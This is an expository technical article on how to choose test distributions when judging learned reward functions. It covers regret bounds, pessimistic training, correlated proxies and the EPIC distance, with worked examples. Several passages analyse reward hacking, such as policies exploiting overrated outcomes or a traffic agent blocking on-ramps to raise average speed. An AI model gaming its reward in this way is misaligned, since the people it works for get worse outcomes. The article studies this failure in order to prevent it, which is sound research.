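# Which State Distribution to Use When Judging Whether a Learned Reward Is Correct

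## Four ways to test a learned reward, and the terms they need

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function is the rule that scores what the agent does. This rule is easy to write for a board game but hard to write for clearing a table, driving in traffic or answering a question helpfully, because people recognise good work in these tasks without being able to put it in a formula. Researchers therefore often fit the reward function to human data, which produces a learned reward. A learned reward may be accurate in situations that resemble its data and badly wrong in others, so any verdict on it depends on the situations in which evaluators check it. They commonly use one of four sets: the situations in the training data, those an expert encounters, those encountered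 by an agent trained on the learned reward, or a broad range chosen in advance.

### States, policies and regret

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, and arrives in a next state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The triple (s, a, s′) is called a transition, and the reward function assigns it a number R(s, a, s′). For a robot in a maze, the state is its position and speed. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. One run of a policy, recorded as a sequence of states and actions, is called a rollout or trajectory.

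The return of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. J(π) is the average return of a policy π over many rollouts, and an optimal policy is one with the highest J.

Two reward functions are in play from here on. The true reward R expresses what people actually want, and outside experiments nobody has it written down. The learned reward R̂ is the approximation. If π* is optimal for R, and π̂ is the policy that training on R̂ produces, then the regret is

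regret = J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂),

with both terms scored by the true reward. A learned reward with zero regret does no harm in that environment, however odd its numbers look.

A policy's return depends only on the transitions it visits, weighted by how often and how early it visits them. This weighting is its state distribution. Rewards on transitions it never visits still matter a great deal to training, because training pushes the policy towards wherever R̂ is high, including places where it may be high by mistake. The learned reward therefore influences which transitions it is later used to score.

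### Learning a reward from human data

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of finding a reward that explains optimal behaviour. The problem is ambiguous because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), describes a common remedy, which is to treat the demonstrator as somewhat random. The probability of a trajectory is assumed to be proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and the fitting procedure searches for the R̂ that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable.

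People can also compare two pieces of behaviour, which is often easier than demonstrating a good one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips of simulated robots and Atari games, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. To turn the answers into a reward they used the Bradley-Terry formula. Write R̂(σ) for the learned reward summed over a clip σ. Then

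P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = exp R̂(σ₁) / [exp R̂(σ₁) + exp R̂(σ₂)].

The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. If the first clip's total is higher by 1, the person has a 73% chance of picking it, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Elo ratings give the odds of winning a chess game in much the same way. Fitting R̂ means adjusting it to raise the probability that the formula gives to people's actual choices. Developers of language models apply the same formula to whole responses and call the fitted function a reward model.

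Labels are the most direct source of data for learning a reward. Annotators can score individual time steps, and ordinary regression then fits R̂ to the scores (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*).

Even unlimited demonstrations or comparisons generally leave some ambiguity about which reward is correct. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much remains in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They add that the ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that still fit the data lead to the same outcome in the intended use.

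### Why the numbers alone mislead

Even when an experimenter has the true reward R, the average squared difference between R and R̂ over all transitions is a poor test of R̂. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons. Multiplying R by a large positive constant leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but can make the difference arbitrarily large. Multiplying R by a tiny number ε and by −ε gives two rewards with nearly identical values that rank policies in exactly opposite orders, unless R is constant.

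Potential shaping is a less obvious disguise. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one can pick any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policies are optimal. Take an agent that walks from a start to a door and from the door to a goal, where the task ends. The true reward is 0 for the first step and 10 for the second, and γ = 0.9, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Give the door a potential of 5 and the other two states a potential of 0. The first step now earns 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and the second earns 10 + 0 − 5 = 5. Both numbers have changed, and the return is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, as before. Nor can the agent profit by pacing between start and door: it gains 4.5 on the way out and loses a discounted 4.5 on the way back.

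This holds in general because the added terms cancel in pairs along a rollout. Only two terms remain: the potential of the first state, which no action can change, and a discounted potential at the end of the rollout, which goes to zero in a task that never ends. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that without more knowledge of the environment, any other kind of addition can make a worse policy look optimal.

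Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore call two rewards equivalent when one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward gives an equivalent reward, because shaping with a suitable constant potential has the same effect. For tasks that end, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues require the potential to be zero at terminal states, which rules out adding a constant. This restriction is right, because an agent that earns a bonus for every step may learn never to finish.

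A fair test therefore has to ignore differences in scale and shaping. It can compare the behaviour the two rewards produce, or it can first convert both rewards to a standard form that is the same for all equivalent rewards, a step called canonicalization. With either method, the tester still has to choose which transitions to test on.

### Four places to test

The training data is the easiest distribution to use. Developers set aside some of the comparisons before fitting and then measure ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response highest. Christiano and colleagues held out a fraction 1/e of their comparisons, about 37%, for each of the predictors they averaged. This test uses human labels that already exist and doesn't require a true reward. Developers hope that accuracy on the held-out comparisons will carry over to the policy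 that training produces. *STARC* objects that the result applies to only one data distribution, and that optimizing the reward necessarily moves the agent to another.

How close the training distribution is to the optimized policy's behaviour depends on how the data was collected. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a loop in which a random policy generates the first rollouts, a person or program compares segments of them, the reward is refit, the policy trains on it, and the improved policy generates the next rollouts. Data from this loop changes as the policy changes, whereas comparisons collected once, in advance, stay fixed.

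The second test uses an expert's behaviour. The evaluator needs demonstrations, and usually some worse behaviour for comparison, and checks that the learned reward scores the expert higher. This doesn't require the true reward. The hope is that a reward that is right along the expert's path is also right in the states where a competent policy will spend its time. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) imitate the rejected trajectories to get a poor policy, improve it in steps towards the expert, and check whether the learned reward ranks the resulting policies in the right order. This also tests the reward on behaviour between bad and good, but it rests on the strong assumption that all the preferred trajectories come from a single policy that is optimal under the true reward. Expert rollouts alone show little about how the reward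 scores blunders, because experts seldom make them.

Testing on the optimized policy means training an agent on R̂ and watching what it does, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. It requires an environment or simulator to train in, a lot of computing, and a way to score the outcome, which is the true reward in experiments and human judges otherwise. People use it because it directly tests whether training on the reward produces good behaviour. For language models, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls a full training run the gold standard but prohibitively expensive. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a language model on a reward model.) A sound reward can also fail the test because the training algorithm did badly, and in medicine or on public roads it may be unsafe to run an untested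 policy at all.

The fourth choice is a coverage distribution, a broad set of transitions that the evaluator picks beforehand, for example from rollouts of an agent acting at random. A reward distance then measures how far R̂ is from R over that set. The main reward distances are EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) and SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance). They need no policy training, but using them to judge whether a reward is correct requires the true reward or a trusted stand-in. Gleave and colleagues suggest a proxy fitted to a much larger human dataset. This test has the most ambitious aim of the four, since the hope is that a single number will predict the regret of policies that haven't been trained yet, perhaps in environments that don't exist yet.

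Labels can sometimes replace the true reward even in a broad test. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes a score from −1 to 1 for how well a reward's ordering of trajectory pairs agrees with human preferences. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses that score to compare learned rewards with a known true reward, because training policies on its long tasks would take too many resources. The paper says this requires a "sufficiently large and diverse set of evaluation trajectories", and obtaining such a set is most of the difficulty.

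### An error that appears only when the environment changes

Gleave and colleagues show why this matters with a small example. An agent can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. An agent trained on this reward goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the same reward leads the agent to C, the state the user likes least.

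The optimized policy and the expert both go only to A, so rollouts from either one cannot expose the error. Held-out comparisons expose it only if they include B against C. Ranking accuracy is two out of three on a test set of all three possible pairs, but perfect on one where every pair includes A. A coverage distribution that includes all three states exposes the error.

The rollout method passes the reward, which Gleave and colleagues count as a false positive. That is fair if the agent may end up somewhere new. But if A will always be reachable, the regret is zero, so passing the reward is correct and the broad test predicts a failure that will never happen. Which test predicts better depends partly on whether the policy will run where it was trained.

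### Distances that skip training still need a distribution

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, call EPIC and its relatives "direct" methods because they compare the reward functions themselves, not the policies those rewards produce. Most of these distances still depend on the choice of test data. EPIC correlates the two canonicalized rewards over a coverage distribution, and the canonicalization averages over a chosen distribution of states and another of actions. If those distributions leave a state out, its reward has no effect on the distance. DARD keeps the coverage distribution and adds a model of how the environment moves from state to state, so that it queries the learned reward mostly on transitions that could occur.

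Broad coverage is also hard to get. Nyanhongo and colleagues give the example of a 10 by 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between cells. An agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo and colleagues designed SRRD for samples with such low coverage, and it too depends on which transitions the evaluator collected.

STARC is the partial exception, because its definition uses the environment's transition probabilities and a choice of norm (a rule for measuring the size of a reward function) but no dataset. Its most practical version also fixes a reference policy for the canonicalization, and in large environments evaluators have to estimate the distance from samples. Gleave and colleagues write that any black-box test of a reward, including the rollout method, "only has predictive power on transitions visited during testing".

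## Theory: how errors in a reward become lost return

If a test is informative only about the transitions it covers, an evaluator needs to know which transitions matter. A short calculation shows that, as long as the environment stays the same, only errors on transitions that the best policy or the optimized policy visits can reduce return.

### Two errors that add up to the regret

Start from the regret, J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂), and add and subtract each policy's return under the learned reward:

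regret = [J_R(π*) − J_R̂(π*)] + [J_R̂(π*) − J_R̂(π̂)] + [J_R̂(π̂) − J_R(π̂)]

The middle bracket is the best policy's return under the learned reward R̂ minus that of the optimized policy π̂. Since π̂ maximizes this return, the bracket is zero or negative, and dropping it cannot lower the total. (If training stops short of the optimum, the bracket is at most the learned return that training missed.) The remaining total is the amount by which R̂ underestimates the best policy's return plus the amount by which it overestimates the return of π̂.

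To express this as an average error, write a policy's state distribution as d_π(x), the share of its discounted time spent on transition x:

d_π(x) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(transition x at step t)

These shares add up to 1, and the policy's return is its average reward under d_π divided by 1 − γ. Changing the reward from R to R̂ therefore changes a policy's return by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the mean absolute error on the transitions it visits. Applying this to both policies gives

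regret ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × ( E over d_π* of |R − R̂| + E over d_π̂ of |R − R̂| )

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to the discounted return, which is 100 at γ = 0.99. Gleave and colleagues prove a closely related bound, with a slightly different split, as a step in proving EPIC's guarantee.

This bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose a task has two outcomes, worth 1 and 0, and the learned reward gives both 0.5. Because they tie, training may settle on the outcome worth 0. The regret is then 1, the sum of the two errors of 0.5.

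In other cases the bound is very loose, because it sums the absolute values of errors that may cancel along a rollout. In the earlier walk from start to door to goal, the shaped reward differs from the true one by +4.5 on the first step and −5 on the second. With γ = 0.9, the discounted absolute errors sum to 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. The best policy and the optimized policy both take this route, so the bound is 2 × 9 = 18, but the regret is zero. Gleave and colleagues avoid this by standardizing both rewards before applying the bound.

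### From the test data to the two policies

Evaluators usually know neither policy in advance. What they have is test data with some distribution D. The density ratio d_π(x)/D(x) connects the two, since it is the number of times more often a policy meets transition x than the test data does. If K is the largest density ratio for either policy, then

E over d_π of |R − R̂| = E over D of (d_π/D) × |R − R̂| ≤ K × E over D of |R − R̂|

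and so

regret ≤ 2K/(1 − γ) × mean absolute error on the test data.

Gleave and colleagues prove this form too, with K large enough to cover each time step separately.

When D is uniform over all conceivable transitions, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For the earlier 10 by 10 grid, with four moves, that is 40,000. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier 2K/(1 − γ) is then eight million, so guaranteeing regret below 1 requires a mean error below about one eight-millionth. If D instead leaves out impossible transitions and is uniform over 400 possible ones, the multiplier drops to 80,000.

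If either policy visits a transition that never occurs in the test data, K is infinite and there is no guarantee. This is common in continuous spaces, where an optimal policy may follow a single path that a broad distribution has zero probability of sampling. To handle this, Gleave and colleagues assume that rewards change smoothly between neighbouring transitions, which lets them replace K with a measure of the distance between the two distributions.

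The density-ratio bound can also be loose, because it treats all of the error as if it were where the ratio is highest. But an evaluator can't simply assume the error is elsewhere, because the overestimates that attract the policy are most likely to persist where data are scarce.

### A small average error and a bad outcome

A one-step task with four outcomes illustrates all of this with small numbers. Because there is only one step, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 1.

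| Outcome | True reward | Learned reward | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.499 |
| X | −1 | 2 | 0.001 |

The learned reward is exact on B and C, which make up 98.9% of the data. It is 0.5 too low on A and 3 too high on X, so the mean absolute error is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 3 = 0.008. If an evaluator draws random pairs of different outcomes from the training data, the learned reward ranks about 97.7% of them correctly. Most of the misranked pairs consist of A and B.

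The optimized policy nevertheless picks X, because 2 is the highest learned reward. The best policy gets 1 and the optimized policy gets −1, so the regret is 2, the maximum in this task. The two-policy bound gives 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. The density ratio is 100 for A and 1,000 for X, so the bound from the test data is 2 × 1,000 × 0.008 = 16, which is useless because it exceeds the maximum regret.

Correcting only the learned reward of X, to −1, makes the policy pick B. The learned reward is then exact on the policy's own rollouts, but the regret is still 0.4 because the policy never tries A, whose learned reward is still too low. Correcting only the learned reward of A, to 1, makes the reward exact on expert rollouts, but the policy still picks X and the regret is still 2.

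| | As learned | X repaired | A repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error on training data | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 97.7% | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Error on expert rollouts (A) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Error on the policy's own rollouts | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Outcome chosen | X | B | X |
| Regret | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |

The reward with A repaired scores better than the reward with X repaired on both training-data measures, but it causes five times the regret. Held-out accuracy can therefore rank two learned rewards in the wrong order even when the test set is unlimited and noise-free.

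The example also applies when developers repeatedly collect new labels from the current policy. Suppose each round labels only the outcome that the policy picks. The first round reveals the reward's error on X, the policy moves to B, and the labels on B confirm that the reward is right there. No later round labels A. To get from 0.4 to zero, the loop has to try outcomes that the reward doesn't favour.

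If an evaluator tests all four outcomes equally often, K is only 4. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the mean error measured this way must be below 0.0125, whereas the mean error on the training distribution would have to be below 0.00005. Uniform testing takes almost no extra effort in a task with four outcomes, but with millions of states its K is also huge.

### Pessimism and coverage of one good policy

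The trouble with X comes from trusting high estimates based on very little data. The obvious remedy is to distrust such estimates. For rewards learned from a fixed set of comparisons, theorists have worked out how much coverage this requires.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards that are weighted sums of d known features of a prompt and response. It assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the weights by maximum likelihood, the usual method. The fitted weights converge to the true ones in the directions in which the comparisons vary, but this isn't enough to guarantee a good policy. In a four-action problem constructed in the paper, the policy that maximizes the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every sample size above one. This example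 doesn't show that maximizing the fitted reward usually fails, but it rules out any general guarantee for that approach under the same coverage condition.

Their alternative is pessimism. Instead of one fitted reward, keep the whole set of rewards that remain plausible given the comparisons, score each policy by its lowest return over that set, and choose the policy with the highest such score. Write V(π) for the lowest return. If the true reward belongs to the set, V(π) is never above J_R(π). For any other policy π_g, the chosen policy π̂ then satisfies

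J_R(π̂) ≥ V(π̂) ≥ V(π_g)

and therefore

J_R(π_g) − J_R(π̂) ≤ J_R(π_g) − V(π_g).

The right-hand side depends only on π_g. It is the largest amount by which any plausible reward underrates that policy, and it is small if the data cover π_g well. The bound doesn't include the error on the optimized policy because a pessimistic score can't overrate any policy, so it is enough for the data to cover a single good policy.

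In the four-outcome task, suppose the comparisons fix the reward of B at 0.6 and C at 0, but only narrow A to between 0.5 and 1 and X to between −1 and 2. The pessimistic scores are 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B, 0 for C and −1 for X, so the policy picks B. Pessimism keeps the policy from choosing X without any new labels. The policy still misses A, but its regret of 0.4 is within the guarantee of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. More comparisons that include A would raise its lower limit, and the policy would switch to A once that limit passed 0.6.

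Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the regret of the pessimistic policy is at most a constant times

√((d + log(1/δ)) / n) × (coverage term),

where n is the number of comparisons. The coverage term measures how far the best policy's average features lie in directions that the comparisons seldom vary. Suppose the best policy differs from the typical response by one unit in a single feature. If only 1% of comparisons vary that feature, also by one unit, the term is √(1/0.01) = 10, and the same guarantee takes 100 times as many comparisons as it would if every comparison varied it. The result also holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so data that cover a merely decent policy guarantee a result about as good as that policy.

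They also prove that no method can improve the dependence on d, n or the coverage term in the worst case, apart from constant factors. Any remaining room for improvement is in the constant, which grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. When one response is far better than another, people choose it nearly every time, so their choices carry little information about how large the gap is.

The guarantee also requires the true reward to be in the plausible set, which fails if the chosen features can't express it or if people don't choose as the formula assumes. Zhu and colleagues note that the algorithm may not work directly when the reward is a neural network. They suggest approximations, such as a penalty that keeps the policy close to the initial policy.

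The test data an evaluator needs therefore depend on how developers will use the reward. If developers simply maximize it, the evaluator needs to check both policies in the two-policy bound. If they train pessimistically, the evaluator mainly needs to check whether the data cover some policy that is good enough.

### Comparisons of whole trajectories need more coverage

When people compare whole trajectories in a task with many steps, their comparisons show which total reward is higher but not which steps earned it. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the pessimistic method to this case and to rewards of any form, including neural networks. They keep every reward function whose likelihood is close to the maximum and choose the policy with the highest worst-case score across those functions. Because comparisons show only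 differences in total reward, the method scores each policy relative to a known set of trajectories, usually those in the data.

Their coverage coefficient is the largest value of a ratio over all candidate rewards. The numerator is a candidate's average error in comparing the target policy with the known trajectories, and the denominator is its root-mean-square error on the recorded pairs. If the coefficient is finite, the gap between the learned policy and the target shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. If the target is the policy that generated the known trajectories, the coefficient is zero, so with high probability the method does at least as well as that policy.

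This coefficient can be much smaller than a density ratio because it counts only errors that some candidate reward could make. In the worst case, when any function of a trajectory is a candidate, it equals the square root of the largest density ratio over whole trajectories. That ratio can be exponentially larger than the ratio for single steps. Zhan and colleagues construct cases in which each step is at most C times as likely under the target policy as in the data, but some whole trajectory is C^H times as likely, where H is the number of steps. With C = 2 and H = 20, the trajectory ratio is about a million.

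They also prove that good coverage of single steps isn't enough in general, however many comparisons people make. In a two-step example, the agent goes up or down at each step, and the data contain only two trajectories, up-down and down-up. The reward is either 1 for every "up" and 0 for every "down", or the reverse. Both trajectories total 1 in either case, so people choose between them at random. The best policy is up-up in the first case and down-down in the second, but no amount of this data can distinguish the two cases. Yet each action makes up half of the data at each step, so the density ratio for single steps is only 2.

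*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that learning from a fixed set of comparisons is strictly harder than learning from a fixed set of recorded rewards, where coverage of single steps is enough. But the worst case needn't be typical. The two-step example works only because the two actions in each trajectory always differ. A policy that chose at random at each step would produce up-up in a quarter of trajectories. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover the single steps of one policy. The guarantee also depends on constants that describe how clearly the preferences identify the reward and how far returns stay within a bounded range.

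Zhan and colleagues also consider comparisons of single actions, in which people judge which action is better assuming ideal play afterwards. In this setting, a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate has a guarantee without any pessimism. The guarantee requires that the data include every available action in the states the best policy visits, and that near-ties between the best action and another be rare. In the four-outcome task, the coverage requirement would mean comparing X often enough to learn that it is bad.

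### Rewards that correlate with the true one

Most developers neither compute a set of plausible rewards nor know the best policy. They have a reference policy, such as a language model before reward-based training, and a learned reward that looks right on that policy's behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves results for this case. It defines a learned reward as a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ by any amount.

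One example is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when the automated cars drive as people do. But a policy trained on average speed blocks the on-ramps, so that cars on the highway move fast while those on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp like that, so this failure can't be predicted from the correlation under normal driving.

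The theorem limits how badly this can go. Let gain_R be the increase in average true reward per step when the reference policy is replaced by π, measured in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference policy. Let gain_R̂ be the same for the learned reward. Then

gain_R ≥ (1/ρ) × [ gain_R̂ − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²) ],

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average density ratio between π and the reference policy, taken over the transitions π visits, minus 1. The earlier bound used the largest density ratio, while this one uses an average.

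The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then writes the learned reward as ρ times the true reward plus a remainder with mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². A new policy can raise the learned reward by raising the true reward, which is what the developer wants, or by visiting transitions with a high remainder more often. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the remainder can contribute at most √((1 − ρ²) × χ²). Any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

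If the reference policy produces the four outcomes A, B, C and X at their training frequencies, the correlation is about 0.94. For a policy that always picks B, χ² is about 1. The learned gain is 0.98 standard deviations and the allowance for the remainder is 0.35, so the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.67, and the actual gain is 0.96. For a policy that always picks X, χ² is 999 and the allowance is 10.9, nearly twice the learned gain of 5.6. The theorem therefore no longer guarantees a true gain, and the true reward falls by 4.2 standard deviations.

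Always picking A gets no guarantee either, because its χ² of 99 gives an allowance of 3.4, which exceeds the learned gain of 0.66. Of the four single outcomes, the theorem certifies only B. Pessimism also led to B, in both cases because the data contain too little information about A.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation between the learned and true rewards is at least 1 − ε. Low held-out error on this training distribution therefore supports a guarantee for policies that stay near it, and the guarantee weakens as the χ² divergence grows.

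The theorem measures improvement over the reference policy, so it implies low regret only if that policy is already close to the best. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when the optimized policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this standard, the policy that picks X is reward hacking. The policy that picks B is not, because its true reward of 0.6 is above the reference policy's average of 0.30, but it still has a regret of 0.4.

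The bound is loose in several ways that Laidlaw and colleagues work out themselves:

- The gain it can certify is at most (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ times √χ². The multiplier is 0.63 at a correlation of 0.9 and only 0.27 at 0.5.
- For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1 there is an environment where some policy improves on the reference policy by both rewards, yet the bound never rises above zero for any policy. (There are also environments where maximizing the bound leads to the best policy.)
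- If π visits anything that the reference policy never visits, the theorem doesn't apply, even when the new behaviour is better.

Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the bound is useful in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the learned or hand-written proxy minus a penalty based on √χ². In a simulator of insulin treatment, where the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health, the reference policy had a true reward of −72.6 thousand. Training on the proxy alone gave −599.0 thousand. Adding the penalty gave −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand from training on the true reward. In a pandemic simulator, the penalty also prevented the collapse, but it raised the true reward only from −12.26 to −11.17, while training on the true reward reached −2.65. Staying near a mediocre reference policy can prevent most of the possible improvement. These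 results also use the best of several penalty strengths, and developers who lack the true reward would find it harder to choose one.

The penalty has to compare how often the policies visit each state, not just how they act there. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on differences in action probabilities can guarantee an improvement. In their counterexample, the reference policy has a small chance at each step of leaving a good state for a bad one, with no way back, and the proxy rates the bad state higher. The new policy doubles that chance. At γ = 0.99, the chance rises from 1% to 2% per step, a tiny change in behaviour. But for rollouts that begin in the good state, the share of discounted time spent there falls from about a half to a third.

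This problem doesn't arise for the usual KL penalty when a language model writes a single reply to a prompt. The model's actions don't affect which prompts it receives, so comparing action probabilities is equivalent to comparing visited states and actions. KL still penalizes very high density ratios less severely than χ² does. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to give different results once developers train language models over several turns of conversation or with tools, because the model's earlier actions then affect the situations it faces later.

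## The EPIC distance: its calculation and its guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem uses the correlation between two rewards on the reference policy's behaviour. EPIC also uses a correlation, but Gleave and colleagues compute it over transitions that the evaluator chooses in advance, after removing shaping. They aim for a number that bounds the regret in any environment whose transitions the evaluator has covered, including ones other than the environment that supplied the training data.

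### From raw rewards to a distance

The first step converts each reward to a canonical form. The evaluator picks a distribution D_S over states and a distribution D_A over actions. Let S and S′ be independent draws from D_S, and let A be a draw from D_A. Then

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)]

Each expectation is an average reward for leaving a state. Suppose shaping raises the potential of s by 1. Every reward for leaving s falls by 1, and so does the average E[R(s, A, S′)], so subtracting that average cancels the change. Raising the potential of s′ by 1 adds γ to the reward for arriving there, but the term γE[R(s′, A, S′)] falls by γ, so adding it cancels the change. The last term, which is the same for every transition, removes any constant in the reward and the constant left by the other two averages.

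The canonical form is R plus a constant and a shaping term whose potential at each state is the average reward for leaving that state. Canonicalization therefore does not change the optimal policies in a task that never ends.

The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over the coverage distribution D and turns it into a distance:

EPIC(R, R̂) = √((1 − ρ)/2)

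The distance is 0 at a correlation of 1, about 0.71 at a correlation of 0, and 1 at a correlation of −1. Multiplying either reward by a positive number does not change the correlation, so it does not change the distance.

An example with two states and no actions shows both steps. All distributions are uniform and γ = 0.5. The reward R is 1 for landing in state 2 and 0 for landing in state 1. The shaped version R′ uses the potentials Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 2.

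| Transition | R | R′ | C(R) | C(R′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 → 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 → 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The raw rewards have a correlation of only 0.71, which would give a distance of 0.38. Under R′, the average reward is 1 for transitions from state 1, −1 for transitions from state 2, and 0 overall. Canonicalizing R′ therefore changes the reward for moving from state 2 to state 1 to −2 + 0.5 × 1 − (−1) − 0 = −0.5. The two canonical forms agree on every row, so the EPIC distance is 0. A reward of 1 for staying in the same state has the canonical form 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5. Its correlation with C(R) is zero, so its distance from R is 0.71.

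In large environments, Gleave and colleagues replace the expectations with sample averages. They draw one batch of transitions from D and another of states and actions, each with 32,768 samples. This requires on the order of a billion reward evaluations, but no policy training.

### What the three distributions do

The coverage distribution D is a distribution over whole transitions, so s, a and s′ can occur together as they would in the environment. Canonicalization, however, draws S and S′ independently, which pairs any state with any other. Wulfe and colleagues point out that EPIC may therefore evaluate rewards on impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Gleave and colleagues allow this on purpose because a transition that is impossible in training may be possible in deployment. But a learned reward is not trained on such transitions and may give them arbitrary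 values, which is why Wulfe and colleagues designed DARD.

Equivalent rewards are at distance 0 whichever distributions the evaluator picks. For other pairs the choice matters, and D_S and D_A determine how far one bad value can spread. Gleave and colleagues prove that changing the reward of a single transition (x, u, x′) by λ shifts the canonicalization's correction to any other transition by at most

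λ × (1 + γD_S(x)) × D_A(u) × D_S(x′).

With 100 equally likely states and four equally likely actions, the largest shift is about 0.0025λ. If D_S instead puts half its weight on x′ and D_A puts half on u, the largest shift is at least 0.25λ. This is their reason for making both distributions broad.

S and S′ must also come from the same distribution for shaping to cancel exactly. Nyanhongo and colleagues show that otherwise a remainder of γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)] is left. The remainder is a constant, so on its own it doesn't affect the correlation. It becomes a problem when the dataset lacks rewards for many transitions, because the average for each state then covers a different set of next states and the remainder varies from state to state.

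### The regret bound

The guarantee follows from the density-ratio bound of the previous section. Rescale both canonical rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over D. The mean squared difference between them is then 2 − 2ρ, which is four times the squared EPIC distance. A mean absolute difference never exceeds the root of the mean squared difference, so it is at most twice the EPIC distance. Putting this into the density-ratio bound and undoing the rescaling gives

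regret ≤ 4Kσ/(1 − γ) × EPIC(R, R̂),

where σ is the standard deviation of the canonical true reward over D. Gleave and colleagues go one step further and replace σ with the size of the original reward. Canonicalization adds three averages to R, none of them larger than R in root-mean-square terms, so σ is at most 4‖R‖₂, where ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square value of R. Their theorem is

J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) ≤ 16K‖R‖₂/(1 − γ) × EPIC(R, R̂).

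K is again the largest density ratio, here taken over all time steps, so no transition at any step is more than K times as likely under π* or π̂ as under D.

The step from σ to ‖R‖₂ has an unstated condition, which holds if D consists of independent draws from D_S, D_A and D_S again. But such a D includes impossible transitions. Skalse and colleagues, including Gleave, note that using a different distribution for the correlation breaks some of EPIC's theoretical results. In tasks that never end, the version with σ doesn't need this condition, so it also covers the more common practice of taking D from recorded rollouts.

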